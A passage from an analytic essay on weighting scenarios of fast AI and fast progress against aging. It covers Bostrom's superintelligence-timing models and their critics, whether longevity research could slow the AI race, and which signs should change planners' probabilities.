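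A body that makes AI policy has different concerns. Suppose that preparing now would prevent ten units of harm in any future with fast AI, mostly by making a catastrophe less likely, and one unit in any future with slow AI. The formula then gives these weights:

| | Probability | Weight for the fund's longevity reserves | Weight for the AI policy body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fast | 20% | 80% | 36% |
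| Only AI fast | 30% | 0% | 55% |
| Only aging progress fast | 2.5% | 20% | Under 1% |
| Both slow | 47.5% | 0% | 9% |

Neither planner gives much weight to the most likely future, because little in it calls for early action. The policy body should give its largest weight to a future that the fund can ignore when setting longevity reserves. An official scenario set that recommended one weight for each scenario would therefore mislead at least one of them.

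They also need different kinds of evidence. The fund only needs to know whether fast AI and fast progress on aging tend to occur together. The policy body can change how fast AI develops, so it needs to know whether AI *causes* the progress. In the joint table, fast progress on aging is 35 percentage points more likely when AI is fast. If AI causes the whole difference, slowing AI until after 2035 could lower the chance of fast progress on aging by up to 35 points. But some of the difference might come from a shared cause, such as a booming economy that pays for both computing centers and clinical trials, in which case slowing AI would lower the chance by less.

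### When an assumption about aging decides an AI question

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) shows how much can depend on what AI would do for aging. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of aging and disease, and superintelligence might be able to save people like them.

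Bostrom takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. In his simplest model, they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, developing superintelligence raises life expectancy if

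(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or x < 1 − 40/1,400, which is about 97%. If success brought only 60 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. So the same person, with the same opinion about the dangers of AI, could accept a 50% risk of extinction or reject it depending on what they believe about aging.

In this model, doubts about a cure for aging lower the 97% less than one might expect. Suppose success has only a 40% chance of bringing 1,400 years and otherwise leaves people with their present 40. The average is then 584 years, and the acceptable risk is still 93%. Even with a 5% chance of a cure, it is 63%. The possible gain is so large that it makes up for the low probability, which is a good reason to distrust the model as a guide to action. Bostrom also tests a version in which each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. Applying his degree of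 curvature to the simple model lowers the thresholds only from 97% to 93% and from 33% to 26%.

Bostrom's later models ask *when* to launch superintelligence, assuming that safety research lowers the risk over time. Waiting makes a launch safer, but people die in the meantime. If p₀ is the risk today, r the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best waiting time is

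t = (1/r) × ln(p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

or zero if that is negative. The table applies the formula with a risk that falls by 5% a year.

| Assumption about aging | Best delay if today's risk is 20% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years without superintelligence, 1,400 with it | None | 9 years |
| Superintelligence brings only 60 years | 12 years | 30 years |
| Other medicine has already halved death rates | 1.5 years | 19 years |
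| Other medicine has already cut death rates by 90% | 35 years | 53 years |

In this model, the best delay in developing superintelligence is longer if superintelligence is less likely to produce a cure for aging, or if medicine improves faster on its own. An AI policy body that used the model would have to commission research on aging before it could work out how long to delay.

Bostrom expects no quick fall in death rates from AI systems just short of superintelligence, since new treatments need trials and then years to reach most of the world. He thinks a sudden change in mortality around that time is more likely to be an increase, because the same systems could help people make weapons. But he accepts that effective treatments for aging could push back the best date to launch superintelligence considerably, even before anyone had received them. If people became confident that death rates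 from aging would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does now.

DaystarEld, a commenter on the paper, fairly objects that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely medicine is to greatly extend life without superintelligence. In the simple model, if medicine had a 5% chance of delivering 1,400 years of life without superintelligence, the acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 92%, and with a 20% chance it would fall to 78%. So the omission matters much more to someone who is optimistic about ordinary research on aging than to someone who thinks nearly all the hope depends on AI.

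The person-affecting premise is more important. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom complains that the model leaves out future generations and ignores what people want. He thinks most people would be appalled by an offer of a 1,000-year life in exchange for even a 1% risk that AI kills everyone, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anybody takes such a gamble. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and that it is worth working out what follows from one part of a moral outlook at a time. He adds that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. That is true, but governments can care less about future people and still care whether there are any.

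Giving even a small weight to future people delays the best launch date considerably. One commenter in the same discussion supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk is 50% today and falls by 5% a year, this assumption moves the best launch date from about nine years away to about 22 and lowers the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

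Another commenter cited a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the simple model would justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that, although each person's chances are the same as in the original gamble. This suggests that average life expectancy leaves out something most people care about.

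Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97% risk, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He tentatively advises moving quickly toward AGI and then pausing briefly before using it widely, because safety research should progress fastest once researchers have the real system to study. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as pushing the work into secret or military programs.

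### Could longevity research slow the AI race?

If people take risks with AI because they hope it will save them from dying, another way to live longer should make them more careful. Binder (2021) concludes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger AI risks than would be best for humanity. A 60-year-old executive who expects to die at 85 would lose 25 years in a catastrophe and might gain centuries from success. If ordinary medicine offered that executive another 100 years, they would have much more to lose from a failed launch and less to gain from a successful one. Some people therefore propose faster longevity research as a form of AI safety work, and Bostrom agrees that it would lengthen the delay in launching AGI that is best for people alive today.

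There is little evidence that fear of death drives the AI race. Companies also compete for money, prestige and national advantage, and a cure for aging would remove none of these motives. Supporters of the idea reply that ambitious people seldom admit to wanting to live forever. That may be true, but their silence is not evidence that they want to. Most governments give longevity research a low priority, so if voters and politicians are impatient for AI, they probably have other reasons.

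Timing is a more serious problem. A large trial of an aging drug takes about eight years, and Metaculus users give AGI an even chance of arriving by April 2030. The proposal works best in futures where medicine advances quickly and AI doesn't, and in the joint table these have a probability of only 2.5%. In most of the futures with effective treatments, AI has already advanced quickly, so the treatments come too late to slow it down. A supporter could answer that extra funding would raise the 5% on which the 2.5% depends, and that people might become more patient as soon as a treatment looked likely. Specialized AI tools for biology might also help, if they could speed up aging research without bringing general AI closer.

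Success could also backfire. If AI helped to find the first effective treatment, its developers would have an excellent argument for going faster.

Even a real delay helps only if safety research is productive enough during it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that may fall at most a year behind schedule, because a rival could otherwise overtake it. The company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development schedule a few months late. By then its computing power has grown, so the schedule uses a smaller share and the rest can still go to safety research. In Gan's scenario, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8% if safety research is productive enough. If it is less than 57% as productive as Gan's central assumption, no policy can keep both the monthly risk and the delay within their limits.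 Nobody has measured that productivity, and the scenario relies on the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the figures show only how much the outcome depends on productivity.

Longevity research is well worth funding because it might prevent much illness. It is unlikely to slow AI, so a policy body that wants a delay should first consider measures that act directly on AI companies.

### Signs that should change the weights

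Weights soon go out of date, so planners should decide in advance which events would change them. The best events to choose are hard to fake and affect a particular number in the joint table.

| Sign | What it should change |
|---|---|
| AI completes long, messy projects inside companies, with results that people use | Raises the chance of fast AI |
| AI-discovered drugs succeed in phase 2 clearly more often than comparable drugs | Raises the chance of fast aging progress if AI is fast |
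| Researchers validate a surrogate endpoint for aging | Raises both chances of fast aging progress, especially the one with fast AI |
| A large trial shows that one drug delays several diseases of aging and reduces deaths | Raises both chances of fast aging progress |
| Death rates after 65 fall by 3% a year or more for several years in many countries | Suggests that fast aging progress has begun |

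A validated surrogate endpoint would probably matter most. In the earlier example of four rounds of research with very capable AI, validating one in the first round saved 12 years. Another drug that merely lowers the reading of an aging clock wouldn't count as validation and shouldn't change the weights much. Neither should a new AI record in mathematics, which is weak evidence of how AI would do in a field where each answer takes years to check.

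Falling death rates are the most direct sign of progress, but the slowest to appear. They can also mislead for a year or two after a pandemic or a fall in overdose deaths, which is why the table specifies several years of falling rates among people over 65. Planners should also watch for signs that progress is slower than expected. If AGI arrived and phase 2 success rates still hadn't risen five years later, the 40% would be too high.

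Planners should use new evidence to update only the probabilities it bears on. Fast AI and fast progress on aging are correlated in the joint table, so a mechanical update after good medical news would also raise the probability of fast AI. That makes no sense if the news came from an ordinary trial that began in 2026, because planners can observe AI progress directly. Evidence about AI is more useful for updating the estimate for aging. By 2035 the fund will know whether AI was fast, and it should then change its estimate for aging from 22.5% to 40% if AI was fast or 5% if it was not, long before death rates could provide any evidence.

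The fund can tie its insurance decision to these signs. If AI proves fast, the expected shortfall rises to 40% × $35.5 million, or $14.2 million, still just below the $15 million price. If researchers also validated a surrogate endpoint and the 40% rose to 60%, the expected shortfall would reach $21.3 million, and the fund should buy. By then, though, insurers would have seen the same signs and raised the price. A fund that intends to wait should therefore either try to buy an option now, such as the right to insure later at today's rate, or promise new members a retirement age that rises automatically with life expectancy.
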